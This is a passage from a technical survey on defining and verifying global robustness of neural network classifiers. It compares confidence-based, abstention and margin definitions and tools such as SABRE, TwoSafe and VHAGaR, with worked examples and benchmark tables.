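For images, D is hard to specify. If D were the set of MNIST test images, no two of which are closer than 0.33, every classifier would satisfy the definition at ε = 0.1, even one that assigned labels at random. If D were the balls of radius 0.1 around those images, the definition would reduce to local robustness at each test image, because the balls are more than ε apart.

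A useful D would have to include all future handwriting and exclude images that show nothing. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, accept that restricting D to meaningful inputs would work in theory, but say that the required formal description generally doesn't exist. Stating mathematically which pictures show a dog is the same problem. Even a perfect description might not leave a gap between the classes. A writer can turn a clear 4 into a clear 9 by closing the top a little at a time, and if all the shapes in between count as handwriting, a chain of small changes still connects the two classes.

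### Bounded output difference

The chain works because "has the same label as" carries over from link to link. "Has a similar score to" doesn't. Katz and colleagues use this in their definition of global robustness, which extends their limit on score changes around one input to a whole domain:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then the scores of every class at x and x′ differ by less than δ.

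(They use the two Greek letters the other way round.) Over 100 steps the scores can now drift by up to 100δ, so the label can change from "stop" to "yield".

A classifier with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to try this out. Its label is the sign of x, and its probability for the positive class is

P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(−10x)).

The classifier applies softmax to a score of 10x for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The probability of "positive" rises fastest at x = 0, so among all pairs of inputs 0.1 apart, it changes most between −0.05 and 0.05, from 0.378 to 0.622, a difference of about 0.245. The classifier therefore satisfies the definition at ε = 0.1 for any δ above 0.245, even though these two inputs get different labels.

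When the scores are probabilities, a bound on their differences also guarantees that the labels of some inputs do not change. If the confidence at x is at least 0.5 + δ, the same class still has more than half of the probability at x′, so the label stays the same. In the example, this covers every input with a confidence of at least 0.745. The true limit at ε = 0.1 is lower, about 0.731, the confidence at x = 0.1.

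One drawback is that someone has to choose δ, and it can't be arbitrarily small. The example's probability climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, which is 20 steps of length 0.1, so at least one step has to raise it by about 0.05. Katz and colleagues expect the two parameters to depend on each other for any network. For raw scores, δ also has no fixed meaning, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes every difference ten times as large without changing any label.

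Lipschitz continuity, a related definition, replaces the pair of numbers with a single number, K. It requires outputs to differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. For the probabilities in the example, K is 2.5, the steepest slope of the curve, so they can differ by at most 0.25 when the inputs are 0.1 apart and by at most 0.025 when they are 0.01 apart.

### Confidence conditions

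The 2024 paper on two-safety properties keeps the comparison of labels but applies it only where the network is sure of its answer:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then x and x′ receive the same label.

The paper argues that a good classifier should be unsure near the boundary between two classes, and that a change of label there is not a defect. Its definition allows each input feature its own tolerance, so a loan applicant's income and age can have different values of ε. In the fade from "stop" to "yield", low-confidence frames put no requirement on their neighbours, so the label no longer has to stay the same throughout.

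The condition means that the network is locally robust, with radius ε, at every input in D where its confidence exceeds κ. Once a verifier has proved this, a user can tell that the local guarantee holds for a new image by checking that the network's confidence is above κ. With only a list of local proofs, the user would have to run the verifier again for each new image.

In the one-dimensional example, the confidence exceeds 0.9 when x is more than ln(9)/10 ≈ 0.22 from zero. The label changes at zero, so the condition holds at κ = 0.9 for ε up to about 0.22.

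Most of the same researchers later decided that the condition was too strict. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call it asymmetric, because only one of the two inputs has to be confident, and propose a symmetric version:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence exceeds κ at both x and x′, then x and x′ receive the same label.

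Athavale and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence. After a few pixels change, it classifies the image as a cat with 60% confidence. This violates the asymmetric condition at κ = 0.8. But if the system rejects every answer with a confidence below 80%, it never acts on the "cat" answer, so they see no reason to count the case as a failure. It would be a failure if the confidence in "cat" were 80% or more, since the system would probably accept that answer.

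In the example, the symmetric condition holds at κ = 0.9 for ε up to about 0.44, because confident inputs with different labels lie on opposite sides of zero. The asymmetric condition already fails at ε = 0.3, because the input 0.25 is positive with confidence 0.92 and −0.05 is negative with confidence 0.62. This pair doesn't break the symmetric condition, because only one of the two confidences reaches κ.

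The factor of two arises because, on a box-shaped domain, the asymmetric condition for ε implies the symmetric one for 2ε. If two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The midpoint therefore shares its label with both, so the two inputs have the same label. The converse is false. Consider a classifier whose confidence is 0.95 everywhere on the positive side and 0.6 everywhere on the negative side. At κ = 0.9, it satisfies the symmetric condition for every ε but does not satisfy the asymmetric one for any ε.

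The drawback of the symmetric version is that the system needs some way to handle rejected inputs. Athavale and colleagues have in mind a warning that brings in a person, but a car approaching a junction may not have that option. An attacker who can't get a stop sign confidently classified as "yield" may be satisfied with preventing any usable answer. The asymmetric condition partly prevents this, because an attacked image keeps its label, though the confidence may be too low for the system to accept it.

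It is still unclear how many real networks satisfy the symmetric condition but not the asymmetric one. Athavale and colleagues found three settings, on three different networks, in which their tool proved the symmetric condition but neither proved nor refuted the asymmetric one. The tool never refuted the asymmetric condition in a setting where it had proved the symmetric one. They acknowledge that the asymmetric condition may be false in those three settings or just harder to prove.

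### Abstaining near the boundary

Another way to break the chain is to give the classifier an extra answer, written ⊥, that means "not robust here". The idea comes from Leino and colleagues (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* states it as a formal condition:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ receive the same label, or at least one of them receives ⊥.

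A classifier that answers ⊥ whenever its confidence is at most κ satisfies this exactly when the symmetric confidence condition holds. Leino and colleagues' network abstains when its top two outputs are too close together, using a cutoff determined by the Lipschitz constants instead of a fixed threshold. In the example, the gap between the two scores is 10|x|, and moving x by 0.1 can change it by at most 1. The classifier therefore abstains when the gap is 1 or less, that is, for x from −0.1 to 0.1. Inputs with different labels are then more than 0.2 apart.

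A band about half as wide would also satisfy the definition. The wider band ensures that every labeled input is at least 0.1 away from the original boundary, so no change smaller than 0.1 can give it the opposite label.

The drawback is that the classifier leaves some inputs unanswered. If x is spread evenly over [−1, 1], the example abstains on 10% of inputs. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by a factor of two would double that to 20%, and finding a tight estimate for a large network is hard. A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so a claim of this kind of robustness is not very informative without the abstention rate.

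### The smallest robust margin

Instead of choosing a threshold and asking whether the network is robust above it, one can ask for the lowest threshold that works. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do this with the margin, by which a class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. (They call it "class confidence", but it is a difference of scores and not a probability.) For a class c and a set of allowed changes, a network is robust at margin m if

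for every input x with a margin of at least m for class c, every allowed change leaves the label at c.

The goal is to find the smallest such m, called the minimal globally robust bound. In the example at ε = 0.1, an input keeps its label if its margin is above 1, or equivalently if its confidence is above about 0.731. This is the asymmetric condition, except that ε is given and we solve for the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare finding this bound to finding the largest robust norm ball around one input, rather than testing a given ε.

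The definition also works for changes beyond norm balls, such as brightness changes, shifts and rotations. The user can restrict the property to particular mistakes, for example by allowing a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck. In one experiment, the change blacks out a three-by-three-pixel square at the centre of a handwritten digit, and the goal is to find the margin above which this can't change the classification from 2 to 3.

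They justify the threshold by stating that no non-trivial classifier could satisfy the obvious definition for any non-trivial change. The chain argument proves this for norm balls. But the claim fails for the blacked-out square, because a classifier that ignores those nine pixels gives the same label with and without the square and can still use all ten labels. The chain argument requires changes that can lead from any input to any other, which the square does not allow.

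The bound is in the units of each network's scores, which makes it hard to compare networks. A network with a bound of 5 isn't necessarily more robust than one with a bound of 8, since its scores may just be smaller. Each class and type of change also has a separate bound, so it is difficult to sum up a network in one figure.

### Average-case measures

All of these definitions concern the worst case, so a single pair of inputs can show that a network violates them. Bastani and colleagues (2016) proposed averages instead, which Seshia and colleagues summarise. Adversarial frequency is how often a network fails to be locally robust at an input drawn from a given distribution. Adversarial severity averages the size of the smallest change that flips the label. Seshia and colleagues also list a measure based on training loss, which takes the highest loss that an allowed change can cause at each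 input and averages it over the distribution.

With x spread evenly over [−1, 1], the example classifier has an adversarial frequency of 10% at ε = 0.1, because only the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 are vulnerable. The same classifier would have a frequency of zero if all the inputs were close to 0.8 or −0.8.

The decision boundary is not a problem here, since it adds only a few inputs to the count of failures. But someone has to specify the input distribution, which for camera images is about as hard as describing the set of meaningful images. Sampling can replace that description as long as future inputs resemble the sample. A low adversarial frequency, such as 0.1%, also does not protect against an attacker who can choose the input.

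### Conditions that hold because nothing reaches the threshold

A small change to the example shows a weakness in the confidence conditions. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 2, so that P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), the model becomes less confident away from the boundary, but the label is still the sign of x and each input is still exactly as far from the boundary. A developer could make this change to a trained network by dividing its scores by five.

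| | P = 1/(1 + exp(−10x)) | P = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sign of x | Sign of x |
| Largest difference in probability at ε = 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.050 |
| Asymmetric condition at κ = 0.9 | Holds up to ε ≈ 0.22 | Holds for every ε |
| Symmetric condition at κ = 0.9 | Holds up to ε ≈ 0.44 | Holds for every ε |
| Inputs with confidence above 0.9 | 78% | None |
| Margin that protects a label at ε = 0.1 | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |
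| Inputs on which the classifier abstains at ε = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Adversarial frequency at ε = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

(The percentages assume that x is spread evenly over [−1, 1].)

With the flatter curve, the highest confidence anywhere on [−1, 1] is 0.88. No input reaches 0.9, so both confidence conditions are vacuously true, even at ε = 2, which spans the whole domain. Replacing the 10 with 100 instead makes the asymmetric condition fail as soon as ε exceeds 0.022. The bounds on probabilities and margins also change with the scale of the scores. The abstention rate stays at 10% because its threshold is tied to the Lipschitz constant, which shrinks along with the scores, and adversarial frequency doesn't use confidence.

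*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* acknowledges that its condition can make low-confidence networks vacuously safe. It argues that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and points to the separate field of calibration, which aims to make confidence match the actual rate of correct answers. Calibration helps when a network is right 99% of the time and reports only 0.6 confidence, but not when the task is hard, because a well-calibrated network that is right 80% of the time may seldom report more than 0.9.

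The paper's own results show how easily a vacuous guarantee can go unnoticed. One of its networks rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The verifier found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7, and the paper concludes that at a confidence of 0.75 or more the network is robust "for all input distances". If this is literally true, it holds for an ε large enough to cover the distance between any two applicants. If one applicant then had a confidence above 0.75, all the others would have to receive the same label. But the counterexamples show that the network uses both labels, so no applicant can have a confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee applies to nobody. The experiments went only up to ε = 1, so the conclusion may be broader than the proofs behind it. Whether the proofs themselves are vacuous depends on the range of the applicants' features.

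The paper also reports that a network predicting whether law students will pass the bar exam is robust for confidences above 0.5. A two-class network has a confidence above 0.5 at every input except an exact tie, so if κ = 0.5 is included, the condition exempts practically no inputs. By the chain argument, the network then gives a single answer throughout any connected domain. Its 94% accuracy is consistent with this, since always answering "pass" would score 94% if 94% of the students passed.

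Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk of vacuous guarantees and added a light check for it. As their tool works through the domain, it runs the network on the central point of each region and records whether the confidence there reaches the threshold. This check found confident inputs for all their networks except the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. They still report proofs for that network at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, but it is unknown whether those proofs cover any inputs. Proofs generally get easier as the threshold κ rises because fewer inputs need protection.

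One confident input is enough to show that the asymmetric condition isn't vacuous. Showing the same for the symmetric condition takes confident inputs in two different classes, because a network that is only ever confident about "stop" can't violate it. A proof of either condition is still of little use if the network is confident on only a handful of inputs, so the most informative figure to report with it is the share of realistic inputs in each class on which the confidence exceeds κ.

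### Guarantees about meaningless inputs

Almost every point in the space of 784-pixel images looks like television static. A definition that quantifies over the whole space therefore applies mostly to images that no camera will produce, and researchers disagree about whether that is good.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen defend quantifying over all inputs as a safe overestimate. Nobody can write down the set of meaningful inputs, but a proof that holds for all inputs also covers the meaningful ones. Athavale and colleagues argue that local checks can miss unsafe behaviour in unexplored parts of the input space, and they consider global guarantees a prerequisite for properly certifying a network.

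A proof of robustness over all inputs also covers photographs, but a counterexample may not involve them. Two nearby images of static with different confident labels show that a network violates the definition, though it may still be robust on photographs. Such images can also hide a guarantee that would hold for photographs alone. Suppose a network can confuse two patches of static with margins of up to 12, but never confuses real photographs with margins above 5. The minimal globally robust bound is then at least 12, so a photograph with a margin of 8 appears unprotected.

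This is why *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* suggests that the version with an abstain answer may suit some applications better. The network can answer ⊥ on pure noise, where its behaviour doesn't matter, and the definition then requires nothing more there. The confidence conditions exempt noise only if the network happens to be unsure about it.

Proving robustness on noise also offers limited protection when a network does receive noise, for instance from a broken camera. Small changes in the static wouldn't change the label, but the network could still classify the static as a stop sign with 99% confidence.

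How much this matters depends on the domain. For ACAS Xu, most combinations of a distance, two angles and two speeds describe a situation two aircraft could be in, so a proof over a box of such values covers few impossible ones. Athavale and colleagues chose a fairly small box for this network, in which two of the five inputs vary by only 0.05 on the normalised scale. Their activity-recognition network has 561 inputs from wearable sensors, and they let each vary independently over its full interval. A person's movements presumably produce only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

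## Checking global robustness: proofs about pairs of inputs

To check global robustness, a verifier has to consider two runs of the network together. Researchers in program verification have long used self-composition for such properties: they join a program to a copy of itself and analyse the two as one program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* applies this method to neural networks.

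### Two copies of one network

The asymmetric confidence condition requires every input within ε of a confident input to get the same label. Self-composition turns this condition into a question about a single network in four steps.

1. Copy the network. The copies have the same weights, but every neuron in the second copy has its own variable.
2. Link the inputs x and x′ by requiring that no coordinate differs by more than ε.
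3. Describe a violation: the confidence at x exceeds κ, and x and x′ have different labels.
4. Ask an ordinary verifier whether any values of the variables meet all these conditions. If so, they give a counterexample pair. If not, the property holds.

The 2024 paper uses Marabou, an existing verifier based on linear programming. Marabou can't express "different labels", so the method runs a separate query for each label to search for an x with that label and an x′ without it. Marabou also can't handle the exponentials in softmax, so the method approximates the confidence with 35 straight-line segments and a maximum.

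This approximation is accurate to within 0.01 for two classes, but the error can reach about a third for five. To guarantee a property for all inputs with a confidence above 0.9, the verifier with five classes has to prove it for every input whose approximate confidence exceeds 0.56, and the property may well be false for some of those.

The test networks were small classifiers for tabular data about people, such as credit applicants. The paper reports sizes of up to 50 neurons, while Athavale and colleagues later put the largest at 15 ReLUs. The robustness queries took about a minute or less. A fairness query, which also compares two runs of the network, checked whether changing only a defendant's ethnicity could change a confident prediction about whether they will reoffend. The tool found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds, but took almost three hours to prove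 that none exists at 0.999.

### Tracking differences instead of values

Marabou searches exhaustively, which is slow. The faster methods for local robustness compute bounds, but applying them to each copy separately doesn't work. The two-input network from the section on local robustness shows why:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let both inputs range over [0, 1] and let ε be 0.1. We want to bound how far apart the outputs for two close inputs can be. Athavale and colleagues, who use the same network as their running example, compute zonotope bounds of [0, 3] for its output. If we know only that each copy's output lies in [0, 3], the outputs could differ by 3. Tighter bounds hardly help, since the narrowest zonotope strip around the ReLU gives [0, 2.5], and even the exact range, [0, 2], allows a difference of 2.

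The true maximum output difference is 0.2, because on this domain f equals x₁ plus the larger of x₁ and x₂, and each of these two terms can change by at most 0.1. The inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2) reach this maximum, with outputs of 1.0 and 1.2. Separate bounds overestimate the difference because they allow one copy to receive (0, 0) while the other receives (1, 1).

Keeping the link between the inputs removes most of the error. A zonotope encloses the second ReLU in a strip, so each output equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus an unknown error between 0 and 0.5. The linear part changes by at most 0.2 between two close inputs. But the errors in the two copies are independent, so they can add another 0.5, for a total of 0.7.

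Tracking the difference between the two copies through the layers works better, and it keeps each copy's error terms out of the calculation. If x₁ and x₂ each change by at most 0.1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, each neuron's output also changes by at most 0.2, and the network's output by at most 0.4.

The bound is still twice the true value, because the sum changes by 0.2 only if both inputs move in the same direction, while x₁ − x₂ changes by 0.2 only if they move in opposite directions. To account for this, let d = Δ₁ − Δ₂ be the change in x₁ − x₂, and let r be the change after the ReLU. Since r lies between 0 and d, it also lies between the parallel lines 0.5d − 0.1 and 0.5d + 0.1. The first neuron is always on, so its output changes by exactly Δ₁ + Δ₂. The output difference is therefore at most 1.5Δ₁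 + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

Finally, we can split on the sign of d. If d is positive or zero, r lies between 0 and d, and the output difference lies between Δ₁ + Δ₂ and 2Δ₁. If d is negative, the output difference lies between 2Δ₁ and Δ₁ + Δ₂. The difference is at most 0.2 in both cases, and this bound is exact.

| Information that the calculation keeps | Bound on the output difference |
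|---|---|
| Separate zonotope bounds of [0, 3] | 3 |
| Separate exact ranges | 2 |
| Linked inputs, independent ReLU errors | 0.7 |
| A range for each neuron's difference | 0.4 |
| A slanted strip for each neuron's difference | 0.3 |
| The same strip, split on the sign of one difference | 0.2 |

The tighter bounds guarantee the label of more inputs. The network labels an input "positive" when f exceeds 1. With a bound of 0.2, every input with an output above 1.2 is guaranteed to keep its label. These inputs make up 48% of the square [0, 1]². With a bound of 0.4, the output has to exceed 1.4, and the guarantee covers only 34.5% of the square.

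### Splitting on differences: SABRE

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a relational neuron as the difference between a neuron's values in the two copies of the network. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of these differences, as in the last row of the table. It checks the definition of global robustness that bounds the output difference, for one chosen output of the network.

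SABRE first runs an earlier tool, RaVeN, which bounds all the differences with strips like the one above. If these bounds are too loose for a proof, SABRE takes the pair of inputs that looks worst under them and runs the real network on it to check whether it is a counterexample. If it isn't, SABRE picks the relational neuron whose split is expected to bring the largest improvement, divides the problem in two and continues with each part.

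Even if SABRE splits every relational neuron, it may not reach an answer. If d is positive, r must lie between 0 and d, but its exact value also depends on whether the neuron is on in each copy. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons always outputs 0. But SABRE allows each neuron's difference to lie anywhere between 0 and d, so the difference it calculates between them doesn't shrink to 0. SABRE is therefore incomplete, though sound, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge.

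They tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest image problems.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

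In total, RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE another 204, which leaves 498 open. For the image networks, "global" means only within a box around one image, in which each pixel can vary by between 2/256 and 12/256. The two inputs being compared differ by at most 1/256 to 3/256 per pixel. A proof covers every such pair in the box but no images outside it, so although these networks have thousands of neurons, the proof applies to only a small part of their input space.

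Splitting on differences was usually better than splitting on whether a neuron is on in one copy. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 problems beyond RaVeN's, while two versions that split on single neurons solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved 23 and the alternatives solved 28 and 31. SABRE fell behind there because of the smallest distance, 1/256, where it solved 5 problems and each alternative solved 16. At 3/256 it was ahead again, by 8 to 4. When the inputs are very close, the differences are already small, so there is less to gain from splitting them. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many unstable neurons. They suggest combining the two kinds of split, which would also address the incompleteness, but say that how to choose between them at each step is an open problem.

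### Pairs inside a zonotope: TwoSafe

Athavale and colleagues use difference tracking for the confidence conditions. Their tool, TwoSafe, carries three linked zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference. Differential zonotopes come from a method for comparing two networks, such as a network and a copy with some of its weights removed. Both networks get the same input, so the difference between the inputs is zero. Global robustness needs a zonotope that contains all pairs of close inputs and no others, and the obvious ways to build one fail.

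Consider one input that ranges over [0, 1], with ε = 0.1. If both copies use x = 0.5 + 0.5a with the same unknown a, the two inputs are always equal, and a proof would miss every pair that matters. Giving the copies unrelated unknowns allows the inputs to be 1 apart. Adding a separate change of up to 0.1 to the second input keeps the pair close, but now that input can reach −0.1 or 1.1, outside the domain, and the tool may report violations there. The solution is to divide the change evenly between the copies:

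x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′

The shared unknown a sets the rough position of both inputs, and b and b′ move them independently by up to 0.05 each. This produces every pair of inputs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1, and no others. Athavale and colleagues checked this result with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

A local verifier can cut its input box in half and check the halves separately, but a global verifier that did the same would miss pairs whose inputs lie on opposite sides of the cut. For the one-dimensional classifier from the previous section, whose label is the sign of x, a verifier that cuts [−1, 1] at zero and checks only pairs within each half finds a single label in each half. It would wrongly conclude that close inputs always get the same label, because the only violating pairs lie across the cut.

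TwoSafe instead splits the range of an unknown such as a. In the example on [0, 1], the case a ≤ 0 covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the case a ≥ 0 covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. These input ranges overlap by ε, so for every close pair, at least one range contains both inputs.

At the output, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different labels. It replaces the condition "confidence above κ" with the condition that the label's score exceeds every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 2.2 for κ = 0.9. Every input with a confidence above 0.9 has such a lead, so the proofs are sound. The converse holds only for two classes. With five classes, a lead of 2.2 over all four other scores gives a confidence of 0.69, so TwoSafe sometimes has to prove robustness for inputs that the specification exempts.

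The experiments used a time limit of two hours per query. The LHC network classifies particles at CERN, and HAR is the activity-recognition network from the previous section.

| Network | ε | κ | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC: 80 ReLUs, 16 inputs | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved in 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 s | Proved in 38 s |
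| ACAS Xu: 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
| HAR: 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved in 11 s |
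| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved in 2.5 s | Proved in 7 s |

On LHC and ACAS Xu, the 2024 method either timed out or reported counterexamples. Wherever TwoSafe had found a proof, the reported counterexamples turned out on inspection to be false alarms. On HAR, the 2024 method ran out of memory every time.

Some entries in the table follow from others. Two confident inputs with different labels violate both conditions, so the counterexample to the symmetric condition for HAR at κ = 0.6 also refutes the asymmetric one, although TwoSafe ran out of memory checking it. A proof of the asymmetric condition also proves the symmetric one, so a user who needs only the symmetric condition may save time by trying the asymmetric one first. On LHC at κ = 0.9, checking the asymmetric condition took 0.7 seconds, compared with 38 for the symmetric one.

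Although HAR was the largest network here, TwoSafe needed no splits for its proofs on it. The symmetric condition on ACAS Xu, which has fewer neurons in more layers, required between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. HAR was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which Athavale and colleagues say helps with other verification problems.

The distances are small. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of a sensor's range, and ε = 0.001 is 1/2,000. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only a restricted box and may be vacuous, for the reason given in the previous section.

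### Solving for the threshold: VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest margin above which no allowed change can alter the label. Their tool, VHAGaR, also joins two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, but then treats the problem as an optimisation. Among the inputs whose label an allowed change can alter, it looks for the one with the largest margin. Any input with a larger margin is safe.

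The encoding is a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each unstable ReLU gets one such variable to represent whether it is on or off. As the solver runs, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The lower bound comes from an actual input that an allowed change misclassifies, and the upper bound from a proof. The bounds are therefore useful even if the solver stops early. If they are 6 and 8, inputs with margins above 8 are safe, at least one input with a margin of 6 can be misclassified, and margins between 6 and 8 are undecided.

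VHAGaR speeds up the search by using relations between the two copies of the network. Suppose the change blacks out a square in an image. Pixels in the square can only get darker, and the others stay the same. If a first-layer neuron has positive weights on the square, its input can only decrease, so it can't be off for the original image and on for the changed one. That leaves three combinations of states instead of four. A neuron connected only to unchanged pixels has the same state in both copies, which leaves two. VHAGaR also derives such relations for later layers where it can.

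It also begins with an attack that adjusts many inputs at once, along with the changes applied to them, to find misclassifications at high margins. A successful attack immediately gives a lower bound and hints about which neurons are likely to be on.

The tests used six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons and limited the solver to three hours. Unlike SABRE's image problems, they covered the whole space of possible images. The average gap between the two bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. When the property was that a black square must not turn a 2 into a 3, VHAGaR found the exact answer, while Marabou's bounds were 86.6 apart. VHAGaR's mixed-integer program without the relations and the attack had a gap of 10.1. Gaps depend on the scale of each network's scores, so the averages are more useful for comparing tools than for judging whether a gap of 1.9 is small.

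### Networks with a known Lipschitz bound

A developer can also build a network whose outputs provably can't change faster than a known rate, instead of analysing a finished one. Each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is a Lipschitz bound for the network. In the two-input example, the first and second layers can each double the L∞ distance, and ReLU never increases it. The product is 4, so inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.4 apart. We got the same bound from a range for each neuron's difference, and it is twice the true value.

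In deep networks the errors multiply. If each layer's factor is 20% higher than its actual contribution to the whole network, the bound for ten layers is about six times too high. Some researchers therefore restrict the weights so that no layer can increase distances, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz bound of 1. Leino and colleagues, whose abstaining classifier appeared in the previous section, instead compute the bound during training, so that training favours networks with useful bounds.

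If the whole list of scores has an L2 Lipschitz bound of K, a change of at most ε in the input can change the lead of one score over another by at most √2 · K · ε. An input therefore keeps its label if its top score leads every other score by more than this. A user can check this for a new input with one run of the network and one multiplication, even when the network is far too large for TwoSafe or VHAGaR.

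Forcing a network's scores to change slowly with its input makes it harder to separate similar classes, which usually lowers accuracy. A small K doesn't by itself show that a network is robust, because scaling down the scores also shrinks K. A better measure is how many realistic inputs have a large enough margin. The choice of distance also affects what a guarantee covers. On a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by ε is an L2 change of 28ε, so a guarantee up to a fixed L2 distance covers uniform pixel changes only up to 1/28 of that distance.

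### What sampling can tell

Sampling takes the least computation. One draws many random pairs of close inputs and checks whether any pair violates the property. If 3,000 independent pairs show no violation, then with about 95% confidence, fewer than one pair in 1,000 violates it. This bound applies only to the distribution from which the pairs were drawn, and violations may still exist.

Random changes are also a poor guide to the worst case in high dimensions. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixels, with half of them multiplied by −1, and each pixel can change by up to ε. The worst change moves every pixel in the harmful direction and alters the score by 784ε. A random change typically alters it by only about 16ε, because most of the effects cancel. A random sample of any feasible size would almost certainly not come near the worst case.

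Some methods sample inputs and run a local analysis on each, which finds the worst change for those inputs but doesn't cover any others. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with two sampling baselines, which can only establish a lower bound on the safe margin. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from sampling random images. For the black square on the digit 2, sampling gave a third of the true value. A user who took that number as the safe margin would have trusted many predictions that the square could change.

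### Are pairs really harder?

Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. This is correct for properties that linear constraints can describe. Two copies of a network can be treated as one larger network, so proving that no counterexample exists remains in coNP, as for local robustness. But Athavale and colleagues say that local verifiers can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier global verifiers could handle only tens.

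Part of the gap comes from doubling the size of the problem. The larger problem is in the same complexity class, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. For example, 20 unstable neurons have about a million combinations of states, while 40 have about a trillion.

The size of the region probably matters more, since far more neurons are unstable over a whole domain than in a small norm ball. An experiment by Fukuda and colleagues isolates this effect fairly well by keeping the two copies and varying only the share of input dimensions that could change. When 12.5% of the dimensions could change, an average of 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two copies were unstable, and SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems. When all of them could change, an average of 406 ReLUs were unstable, and SABRE solved 24. The same difficulty arises for requirements about single inputs across a large domain, such as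 the original ACAS Xu properties, whose first proofs could take days.

The rest of the gap is due to the tools. On the LHC network at κ = 0.99, the 2024 method ran for two hours without an answer, while TwoSafe answered the same question on the same machine in 2.4 seconds. Local verifiers have had years of such improvements. The theoretical remark is still correct, but it concerns reductions between problems and is not a basis for estimating running times.

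### Writing the question down

To try a verifier on global robustness, a user first has to state the property in a form it accepts. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB has no way to refer to a second run of the network, so the user has to merge two copies of the network into a single network with twice as many inputs.

The condition that the two inputs are close then becomes a constraint between input variables, such as x₁ − x′₁ ≤ 0.1. But many verifiers accept only a separate range for each variable, because they were designed for L∞ norm balls.

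Boetius and Leue, in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, solve this with two small auxiliary networks. One generates the inputs to compare, and the other checks the results. For the example on [0, 1]², the generating network takes x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two changes t₁ and t₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. It outputs the original input together with the changed one, x′ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + tᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ + tᵢ − 1). This formula adds the change and clips the result to [0, 1]. The network therefore generates exactly the pairs in the domain that are at most 0.1 apart, using four inputs that each have a fixed range.

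Two copies of f then process the pair, and the checking network computes δ − |f(x) − f(x′)|, using the fact that |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Together, these parts form one ReLU network with four inputs and one output, and the property holds exactly when that output is never negative. An ordinary verifier can try to prove this without special support for pairs. Other checking networks can express conditions such as monotonicity.

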